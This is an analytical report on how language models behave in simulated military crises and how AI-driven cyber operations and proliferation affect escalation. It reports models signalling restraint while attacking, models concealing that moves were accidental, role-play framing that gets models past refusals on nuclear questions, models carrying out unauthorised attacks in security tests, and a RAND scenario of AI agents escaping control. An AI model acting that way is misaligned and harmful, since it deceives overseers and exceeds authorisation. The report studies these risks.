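In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated a 14-day crisis among eight countries, all run by the same language model, and repeated it with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises the results, noting that every model showed some initial escalation, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, performed worst. Nobody would have offered that version as a military adviser, so its behaviour is better evidence of the value of that training than of how products on sale behave.

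Those games had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. In the second half of the game, they learned that a new AI weapon had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The models then played the same game by simulating whole teams of advisers.

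The models' choices overlapped a good deal with the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were no closer to human behaviour. Some of the differences were dangerous. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, possibly because protecting American lives ranked higher on the list.

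The simulated advisers also agreed with each other too readily, in what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Making them all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. A leader who asks such a model to simulate a debate among advisers may get the appearance of dissent but no adviser who would have stopped the plan.

Drinkall examined whom three newer models attacked in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on them per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, and the models accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. An armed force that picked one of these models over another would therefore also be choosing how much risk to civilians to accept, perhaps without knowing it.

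### Payne's nuclear crisis games

All these models are now old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more recent ones and a more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

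In each turn, the model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could announce restraint and still attack. Both sides moved at once and saw each other's choices only after the turn was over.

The menu had 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only descriptions, while Payne's program gave each action a number:

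| Number | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Eight kinds of concession or withdrawal |
| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | First nuclear signal |
| 450 | Nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | Threat to destroy major cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The program also simulated accidents. Whenever a model took an action of 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of moving that action one to three steps up the ladder. It disclosed the accident only to that model.

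Nuclear pressure seldom made an opponent back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after 25% of them. Most of these actions were signals and threats. After actions of 450 or more, the share was 18% by one of his counts and 14% (4 of 28) by another. The paper gives no comparable rate for conventional moves, so these figures don't establish that nuclear threats were less effective than other threats.

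No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The models did choose to return to their starting positions 45 times, about 7% of all choices. Many diplomats would call that a withdrawal, so the result depends partly on the ladder scoring this option as zero rather than as a concession.

The rules and instructions also discouraged concessions. The side that took the higher-numbered action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won the game. In one scenario, the models read that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A refusal to concede may therefore be a sensible response to the rules and instructions, and it is hard to tell how far it reflects a fixed trait of the model.

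GPT-5.2 changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, which they seldom reached. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
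| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it when there was no deadline, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. In a contest over mineral deposits that had a deadline, it ordered a nuclear strike in the last turn, reasoning that it was behind and would have no later chance to recover.

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that GPT-5.2's six losses would include all four games without a deadline. But the games with deadlines also used different stories, including the one that threatened annihilation, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. The safest reading is that urgent, desperate situations removed most of GPT-5.2's restraint. Real crises have deadlines, like the one on the commander's screen, so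 testing an AI adviser without time pressure could make it look safer than it is.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although Payne's program had prompted them to consider it. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the common human error of blaming other people's character for what circumstances caused. Yet a model that assumes a nuclear move is deliberate will be right most of the time if only 5 to 15% are accidents. It is more worrying that the models that knew their own moves were accidental did not say so. India, by contrast, admitted after two days that its missile had flown into Pakistan by accident in 2022.

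### Where the 95% figure comes from

Many news reports said that AI models used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. Payne's paper uses that figure for two things. He writes in one passage that both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and deployments, in 95% of games, and in another that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. Both can be true, since 95% of the 21 games is 20 games.

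News reports repeated the second statement, which is too strong. Payne counts every action numbered 450 or higher as tactical use, but 850 and 950 are threats against cities and involve no detonation. The count apparently also includes accidents, because his table credits GPT-5.2 with two all-out nuclear attacks that it did not choose. It had chosen actions 950 and 725, and the program raised them to that level. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war.

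In 20 of 21 games, at least one side took an action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, sometimes only as a threat and sometimes by accident. That is a lot of nuclear escalation, but counting games makes it sound much more frequent than counting decisions would, because a game counts if either side takes one such action in up to 40 turns. The models made about 650 choices in all, and only 28 choices at this level were followed by another turn.

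### Asking the same question five times

Payne described Claude as a "calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 as a Jekyll and Hyde, and Gemini as a madman. These labels are based on only 14 games per model, spread over seven scenarios and three opponents. A later study asked models the same questions repeatedly.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Each scenario had several versions, which differed in the country the model advised and in how the question described the danger. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force.

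The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23% of their answers. Two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, had the lowest and highest rates respectively. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. These rates are far below the 95% in the headlines, although that figure measures something different. An adviser that suggests a nuclear threat in one answer out of five could still do harm in a crisis where the other side takes threats seriously.

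The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Suppose a model responds to a certain crisis with a conventional threat 80% of the time and a nuclear threat 20% of the time. Five runs will all agree only about a third of the time. If two officers each ask it once, there is a 32% chance that they get different answers. They might then disagree about whether the model is cautious or aggressive, though they used the same software. In a long game the differences between runs grow, since an unusual answer in the second turn changes everything that follows.

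Although the models answered inconsistently, 27 of the 28 possible pairs differed significantly on escalation when averaged over many scenarios. The inconsistency does undermine claims about a model's character that rest on one answer or a few games. DeepSeek is the clearest example, because 78% of its nuclear answers came from questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and chose no escalation more often than any other, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

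A model's behaviour on one subject was also a poor predictor of its behaviour on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. In Payne's study, the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4 was the hawk, reaching an action of 450 or more in 86% of its games. The difference in version may explain some of that contrast, but the change in the test from a quiz to a contest with a winner probably explains more.

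### From games to real advice

Most of the earlier games took place between invented countries, which keeps a model from repeating what it has read about real ones. But real advice concerns real countries, and Jensen and colleagues found that naming a different country greatly changed the models' answers. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

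Role-play is a more serious problem. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study took part once the question became a move in an academic game about a fictional resource called "oranium". In Payne's games, one of Claude's explanations likewise cited what "the scenario explicitly states", as a player would cite the rules. The games therefore show how models behave as players in a contest, and a model that helps a real staff might refuse or be more careful.

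A military user could describe a real crisis as an exercise to get an answer that a model would otherwise refuse to give, and planners run exercises all the time. The wording of a request can also affect a model's advice in stranger ways. According to Jensen and colleagues, the same study found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

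Fixed menus of options exclude much of what diplomats do, such as sending private messages, making conditional offers and requesting more information. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by adding "none of the above" to a small sample of questions. Models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and usually proposed a mixture of the listed options, such as diplomacy with some force in reserve. The menu therefore distorted the answers somewhat but did not fully determine them. Real planning staffs also give commanders a short list of options, so the test resembles real planning in this respect.

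The lack of human comparisons is harder to excuse. Payne's games had no human players and the benchmark has no human answers, so nobody knows whether experts would have answered more than 43% of the questions consistently or made fewer nuclear threats. Lamparth and colleagues did have human players, but they tested models that companies have since replaced several times. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models than the ones Payne used. The results so far give little basis for predicting whether newer models would be more or less restrained.

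None of these experiments tested how commanders respond to a model's advice on using force. The aircraft tests measured how people respond to advice about a picture, and the games measured what models recommend. The risk of war depends on how often models recommend escalation and people wrongly accept it, which nobody has measured. An extreme recommendation may be less dangerous than one slightly more forceful than the officer would have chosen, because a sane officer will notice the extreme one but could easily accept the other.

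### Reducing escalation in model advice

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive without retraining it. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each variation ten times.

The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. They also tried three additions to the instructions: a short summary of research on escalation, a request to think privately about balancing goals against risks, and a request to think privately about ways to de-escalate. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack.

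| Variation | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Research summary | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Think about goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

There were no nuclear attacks in the games with the de-escalation request, but there were only about six across all ten original games. Escalation still grew over the 14 days in every variation the researchers tracked. By the last day, the escalation score was 11.1 in the original games, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation request.

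Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results support the narrower claim that a careless set-up exaggerates how aggressive a model has to be. They tested one small model in one scenario and did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to everything would score very well. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2's play showed the risk of being too predictably restrained.

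If adding fewer than fifty words to a model's instructions can make its advice gentler, adding different words could presumably make it harsher. An eager aide or a leader with a grudge could tell it to think about how to punish the enemy. Changes to the instructions should therefore need a second person's approval, like changes to a drone fleet's target list.

Lowering the temperature can also mislead, because the model repeats its most likely answer and looks confident even if another answer was almost as likely. A commander may find it more useful to ask the question twenty times at a normal setting and see, for example, that the model advised waiting in eleven runs and attacking in nine. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeated runs and a random order of options for testing models, and both would be easy enough to use in real planning.

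Changes to the model can do little about automation bias, which depends on the person and the procedure. One simple measure is for commanders to write down what a vehicle looks like before they see the software's label, so that they can compare the two. Participants in the aircraft experiments followed the same order, giving their own answer before they saw the software's. This measure does not help with the 390 vehicles that never reached the screen. The software could also show a few of those, picked at random, to give the commander some chance of noticing what the ranking had missed.

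## How cyber weapons and automated cyber operations affect escalation

An officer who checks a label assigned by software against a camera image still relies on the network that delivered both. An enemy inside that network could alter the image, shut the system down at a critical moment or only spy on the data, and the officer would probably not know which to expect. Most theories of how cyber operations could widen a conflict start from that uncertainty. However, states have broken into each other's computers for decades, and these intrusions have rarely drawn a military response. People ran most of those operations, but AI systems can now do much of the work.

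### How an intrusion could widen a conflict

Spying on a network and preparing to sabotage it both begin with secret access, so a victim who finds an intruder has to guess at the purpose. In December 2020 the United States learned that Russian hackers had entered government networks through tampered software updates. Senator Dick Durbin called this "virtually a declaration of war", but no evidence has emerged that the hackers did more than steal information. In February 2024 American agencies judged that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt power, water and transport networks in a future conflict, because the networks it had entered held little worth stealing. China denied this. Such investigations can take months, but a government in a crisis may have only hours to decide how to respond.

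A victim can also blame the wrong attacker. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected the Iraqi government. The culprits were two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who had coached them. Some attackers plant false evidence. The malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. A third country could use the same trick to set two rivals against each other.

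Access is also easy to lose. If the victim updates its software or replaces a machine, the attacker may lose a way in that took months to find. The attacker cannot deter the victim by revealing its access, as a state might by parading its missiles, because the victim would then cut it off. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. A state that has such access in a crisis has a reason to use it soon, and to send aircraft or missiles while the enemy's systems are down.

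The most dangerous misunderstanding would involve nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles. A state that hacked them to protect a conventional attack could leave American leaders unsure whether a nuclear attack was coming. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that the interdependence of conventional and nuclear command adds to the confusion cyber operations can cause.

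The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) argues that the danger depends on how a state builds its network. If all orders pass through one efficient command centre, an attack on that centre could disable the whole arsenal, which gives states a reason to use nuclear weapons deliberately and early. A complex network that mixes nuclear and conventional traffic makes inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely, because an intruder may damage something without knowing what it does.

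### Disrupting or deceiving an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons give an intruder more to interfere with than crewed ones do, since they rely on sensors, stored maps and software updates, and nobody is on board to notice that something looks wrong. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone and said its forces had taken control of it in flight. American officials blamed a malfunction, and outsiders still cannot say who was right. That uncertainty would have been a problem in itself if the aircraft had been armed and had hit something.

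A state can deceive an autonomous weapon without hacking it. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and in 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that this makes it hard for image-recognition software to identify them as planes. Hiding a bomber does not endanger bystanders, but an enemy that can disguise a bomber may also be able to make a ferry look like a landing craft. If a drone sank the ferry by mistake, the drone's owner would get the blame.

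A commander who suspects that an intruder is about to disable a drone fleet can ground it or launch it while it still works. Grounding seems much more likely in peacetime, but on the eve of a war the commander might well prefer to launch. No state is publicly known to have hacked an autonomous weapon and caused it to attack the wrong target.

### Why cyber attacks have rarely led to military force

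The best-known dataset on cyber conflict lists publicly known operations between rival states and records the target, aim and severity of each. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, who helped build it, analysed 192 operations from 2000 to 2014 in their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018). Most involved spying or minor disruption, and only about one in twenty led to any concession. Victims usually did not respond, or responded at a similar or lower level. A later version of the dataset includes more than 400 incidents up to 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations and the European Repository of Cyber Incidents keep broader lists.

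All of these lists leave out operations that nobody has made public. The missing operations probably include a lot of spying but few that led to escalation, because a military attack in response would be hard to keep secret.

Even severe cyberattacks have tended not to provoke military retaliation. Iran did not respond with military force after Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges, but American officials blame it for flooding the websites of American banks with traffic and for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. In 2017, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and, by a White House estimate, caused $10 billion in damage. Western governments responded with sanctions and criminal charges.

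The clearest exceptions were strikes by states on armed groups they were already fighting. An American drone strike killed Junaid Hussain, a hacker for the Islamic State, in 2015, and Israel bombed a building used by Hamas hackers in Gaza in 2019.

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica and Shawn Lonergan attribute this restraint to how cyber operations work. A useful attack takes long preparation and access to a particular target, so a government that wants to hit back at once often has nothing ready. The effects are hard to predict and usually temporary, which makes cyber attacks a poor way to punish an opponent. Secrecy also lets the victim play down an attack without losing face. The Lonergans add that a government can use a cyber operation to show displeasure while signalling that it does not want a war. The American cyber attack on Iran in 2019, which replaced an air strike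 that Trump had cancelled, is an example.

Public opinion may also limit escalation. In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after a conventional attack with the same effects.

### The wargames on nuclear command

No state is known to have disabled a rival's nuclear command during a crisis. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used wargames to study how leaders might behave if they could do so, or if they feared that a rival could. They ran the games with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, universities and sites in Norway, Thailand and Argentina.

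Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour incited an uprising in a disputed region and declared that it now ruled there. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and players learned that it was considering a nuclear first strike.

The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The first group had an exploit, a way to break into the enemy's nuclear command and stop it from launching. The second learned that the enemy had such an exploit against them. The third was in both situations, and the fourth was in neither. The descriptions gave each exploit a high chance of success but did not specify how long it would last.

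| What the team had | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used the exploit, scenario 1 | Used the exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | | | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | | | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had an exploit. If half of the teams had an exploit and it had no effect on nuclear use, the chance that every team using nuclear weapons would have one is about 1 in 500.

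The vulnerable teams were mostly more cautious, and some players explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. Many theorists had expected the opposite, that a state would strike early if it feared losing control of its weapons. Teams with an exploit tended to trust it too much, although the researchers had used the same words to describe the uncertainties of the exploit and the vulnerability. In the second scenario, about 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

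The exploit also encouraged teams to attack by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about trying to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Nineteen of them combined a cyber attack with other military action, such as air strikes, and only four planned military action without a cyber attack.

Some teams that were vulnerable to cyber attack planned to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that such an attack could not prevent retaliation. One team ordered commanders to retaliate after a successful attack on its nuclear command, even if no nuclear weapon had gone off. Under that order, a false report of an attack could start a nuclear war.

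These percentages are uncertain because groups averaged fewer than thirty teams, so 21% is only five or six teams. Teams also wrote plans without facing an opponent who could respond. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than any they thought likely to exist, so the games show what leaders might do if they believed in such a weapon. Many teams invented one, which suggests that leaders may come to believe in one fairly easily.

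### What automation changes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over simulated company networks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over this network in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

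GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and AISI put the median cost at $168. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop public users from using them this way, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A military network with alert defenders would be harder to enter and much harder to stay in unnoticed.

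Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category. The best-protected systems, which presumably include nuclear command, may therefore remain out of reach for now, though ordinary power companies and ports are more vulnerable.

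Such abilities soon spread beyond a few companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, but warned that open models might take longer to match the latest jumps. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, by about June 2027. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can no longer prevent hostile actors from getting these abilities.

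Real attacks have changed less than test results have. In September 2026, the summer's record number of software fixes had not yet brought a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). So far, AI has mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. This matters most for small states and armed groups, which already had motives to attack but lacked skilled staff.

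### Does the old record still apply?

Automation removes some of the obstacles to escalation that the Lonergans describe. A government with software that can find a way into a new network within hours is more likely to have a response ready when its leaders are angry. Secrecy will still let victims avoid responding, but less easily if hundreds of companies are under attack at once. The limited damage from most cyber attacks should continue to discourage military retaliation, unless automation makes deadly attacks on hospitals or power grids more common.

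More attacks could lead to escalation even if each one is no riskier than before. Suppose each operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of provoking military retaliation. The chance of at least one retaliation is then about 24% over 270 operations (1 − 0.999²⁷⁰) and about 93% over ten times as many. A record without retaliation on the scale of the existing datasets therefore cannot rule out a risk of this size. Governments have also presumably avoided the operations they thought most likely to start a war, and newcomers may choose less carefully.

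Software may also attack a target that nobody chose. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A military system could likewise attack a foreign hospital without authorisation. The 2017 malware is a partly reassuring precedent, because it spread automatically far beyond Ukraine without leading to military retaliation, but its victims had months to work out what had happened.

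Automatic retaliation would take that time away. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told Wired magazine that the agency was working on a program called MonsterMind that could detect incoming attacks and strike back by itself. The agency has not confirmed this. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries, so the program might hit an innocent one. Purely defensive automation, such as cutting off an infected machine, carries much less risk of this kind. The US Army is still working out how much human control AI defences need. Breaking Defense reported that, after an exercise set in a 2027 cyber war, the Army's principal cyber adviser suggested commanders might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime.

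### RAND's exercise on an attack of unknown origin

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Participants played senior officials advising an American president. In the scenario, a cyber attack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, investigators traced it to AI agents that had escaped human control and were spreading around the world.

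Before that news arrived, the participants' advice depended largely on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for steps to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. Mobilising against China would have made that cooperation very difficult, so wrongly blaming China in the first week could have ruined the response needed in the second. Participants also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

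Current or former government officials filled 17 of the exercise's 50 places across four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Each run lasted two hours and had no team playing China, so the exercise did not test whether Beijing would have offered help or taken American preparations as a threat. RAND also chose a scenario in which AI agents took over factories, which goes well beyond anything models have done. The problem in the first half doesn't depend on such capabilities, though, because a state or a criminal group using AI could create the same uncertainty.

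American officials may not have decided how they would respond even to a more ordinary attack. Harding and Dickson, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, ran wargames on a deadly cyber attack and concluded that US policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. RAND's participants found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

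## Why more armed parties can mean more risk

The players in RAND's exercise gave different advice depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a runaway AI system. With only two armed parties in the world, a government under attack would know whom to blame. Each additional party is another suspect and has its own quarrels, allies and fears.

### Counting the pairs

Among *n* states there are *k* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair had a 1% chance of a serious clash each year, independent of the other pairs. The chance of at least one clash in a given year would then be 1 − 0.99^*k*.

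| States | Pairs | Chance of at least one clash in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.6% |
| 9 | 36 | 30.4% |

The 1% is invented, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and estimates nothing about the world.

Which states acquire the weapons matters much more than how many do, because some pairs of states are far more likely to fight than others. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites research on long-running rivalries finding that roughly 5% of pairs account for a disproportionate share of wars. Nine states form 36 pairs, so 5% is about two pairs. If those two each have a 10% yearly chance of a clash and the other 34 each have a 0.05% chance, the chance of at least one clash in a year is 20.4%. A tenth state with no rivals would add nine pairs but raise that chance only to 20.7%. If every pair instead had a 1% chance, the same newcomer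 would raise it from 30.4% to 36.4%.

Alliances and shared borders help wars spread, so real pairs are not independent either. In the extreme case, all 36 pairs clash together or none do. The yearly chance of any clash then drops to 1%, but the clash involves all nine states. The average number of clashing pairs is 0.36 a year whether or not the pairs are independent, so occasional border fights and a rare general war can have the same average.

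### Weapons built for one rival can alarm another

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In a letter to President Clinton, its prime minister pointed first to the threat from China and also mentioned Pakistan, which tested its own weapons later that month. Similarly, the United States placed a missile-defence battery in South Korea in 2017 to stop North Korean missiles. China objected that the radar could reach into its territory, and punished South Korean companies.

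Two states that each want to match the other can both be satisfied, for example with 100 drones each. With three states, this may be impossible. Suppose A wants as many drones as B and C have together, while B and C each want as many as A. If B and C have 100 each, A wants 200. B and C then want 200 each, so A wants 400. Only limited budgets or a change of mind about what is enough can stop the build-up. No government follows such a crude rule, but the United States faces a version of the problem. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that American planners expect that by 2030 they will, for the first time, face two major nuclear powers, Russia and China.

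Autonomous weapons probably add to this risk, since their software determines which enemy they can be used against. A drone boat that recognises one navy's ships may need only new training images to recognise another's. A state that buys a thousand of these boats against its northern neighbour can't easily reassure its southern neighbour that it isn't also a target.

### Hidden strength

Fighting harms both sides, so there is normally a deal that both would prefer to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why sensible leaders might still fail to agree on one.

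One source of risk is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. A weak state will claim to be strong, so a strong state's claims prove nothing. To be believed, the strong state has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and that can bring war closer.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Those estimates add up to well over 100%, so at least one side was wrong. Japan had better spies, and it knew how much its own untested army had improved. It could not correct Russia's mistake by telling Russia this, because Russia would have dismissed the claim as a boast, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by revealing enough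 of it to be convincing.

A state whose advantage lies in software is in much the same position as Japan. If it demonstrates its drones well enough to impress a rival, the rival may also learn how to fool them.

States used to limit such errors by counting each other's weapons. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but by September 1961 satellite photographs had helped bring the official estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do.

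Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that military and civilian AI are often identical and closely intermixed, so inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on markers, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful about monitoring attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. States could keep the data centres that train such models apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspections would expose fewer secrets. That seems workable for a few enormous data centres, but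 it would do little for drones, whose software fits on a cheap module.

Fearon also describes a problem that arises only with three or more parties. If a leader makes a concession to one rival, others may think that the state cannot endure a war and make demands of their own. To avoid this, the leader might choose to fight a destructive war over a minor issue. Some historians explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. The temptation to fight is greater when a state's strength is hidden, because a concession then reveals much more about it.

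### Expected shifts in power

Fearon's other main reason for war is that states cannot always trust each other to keep an agreement. He compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. States are in the same position when their weapons give an advantage to whoever fires first, as swarms of armed drones at close range may do.

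A foreseeable change in power has a similar effect. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100, of which 10 comes from holding it this year and 90 from holding it afterwards. Today each side would win a war half the time and lose 20 by fighting, so a war now is worth 30 to A. Next year, new weapons will let B win nine times out of ten. A war would then be worth less than nothing to A (a tenth of 90, minus 20), so B could demand everything. The most that B can hand over before then is this year's 10, so A does better by attacking now, which is worth 30.

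A and B would both prefer to divide the territory evenly and permanently, which would give each of them 50. B would willingly promise this today, but A knows that B would have no reason to keep the promise next year.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to a state about to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk that a rival would attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could prevent such an attack by proving it would not abuse its lead. One difficulty is that if AI made the country vastly richer, a sum of money that looks like a serious guarantee today might later be trivial to it. Another is that leaders' intentions may change once overwhelming power is within reach, so a rival has reason to worry even if it believes those intentions are good now.

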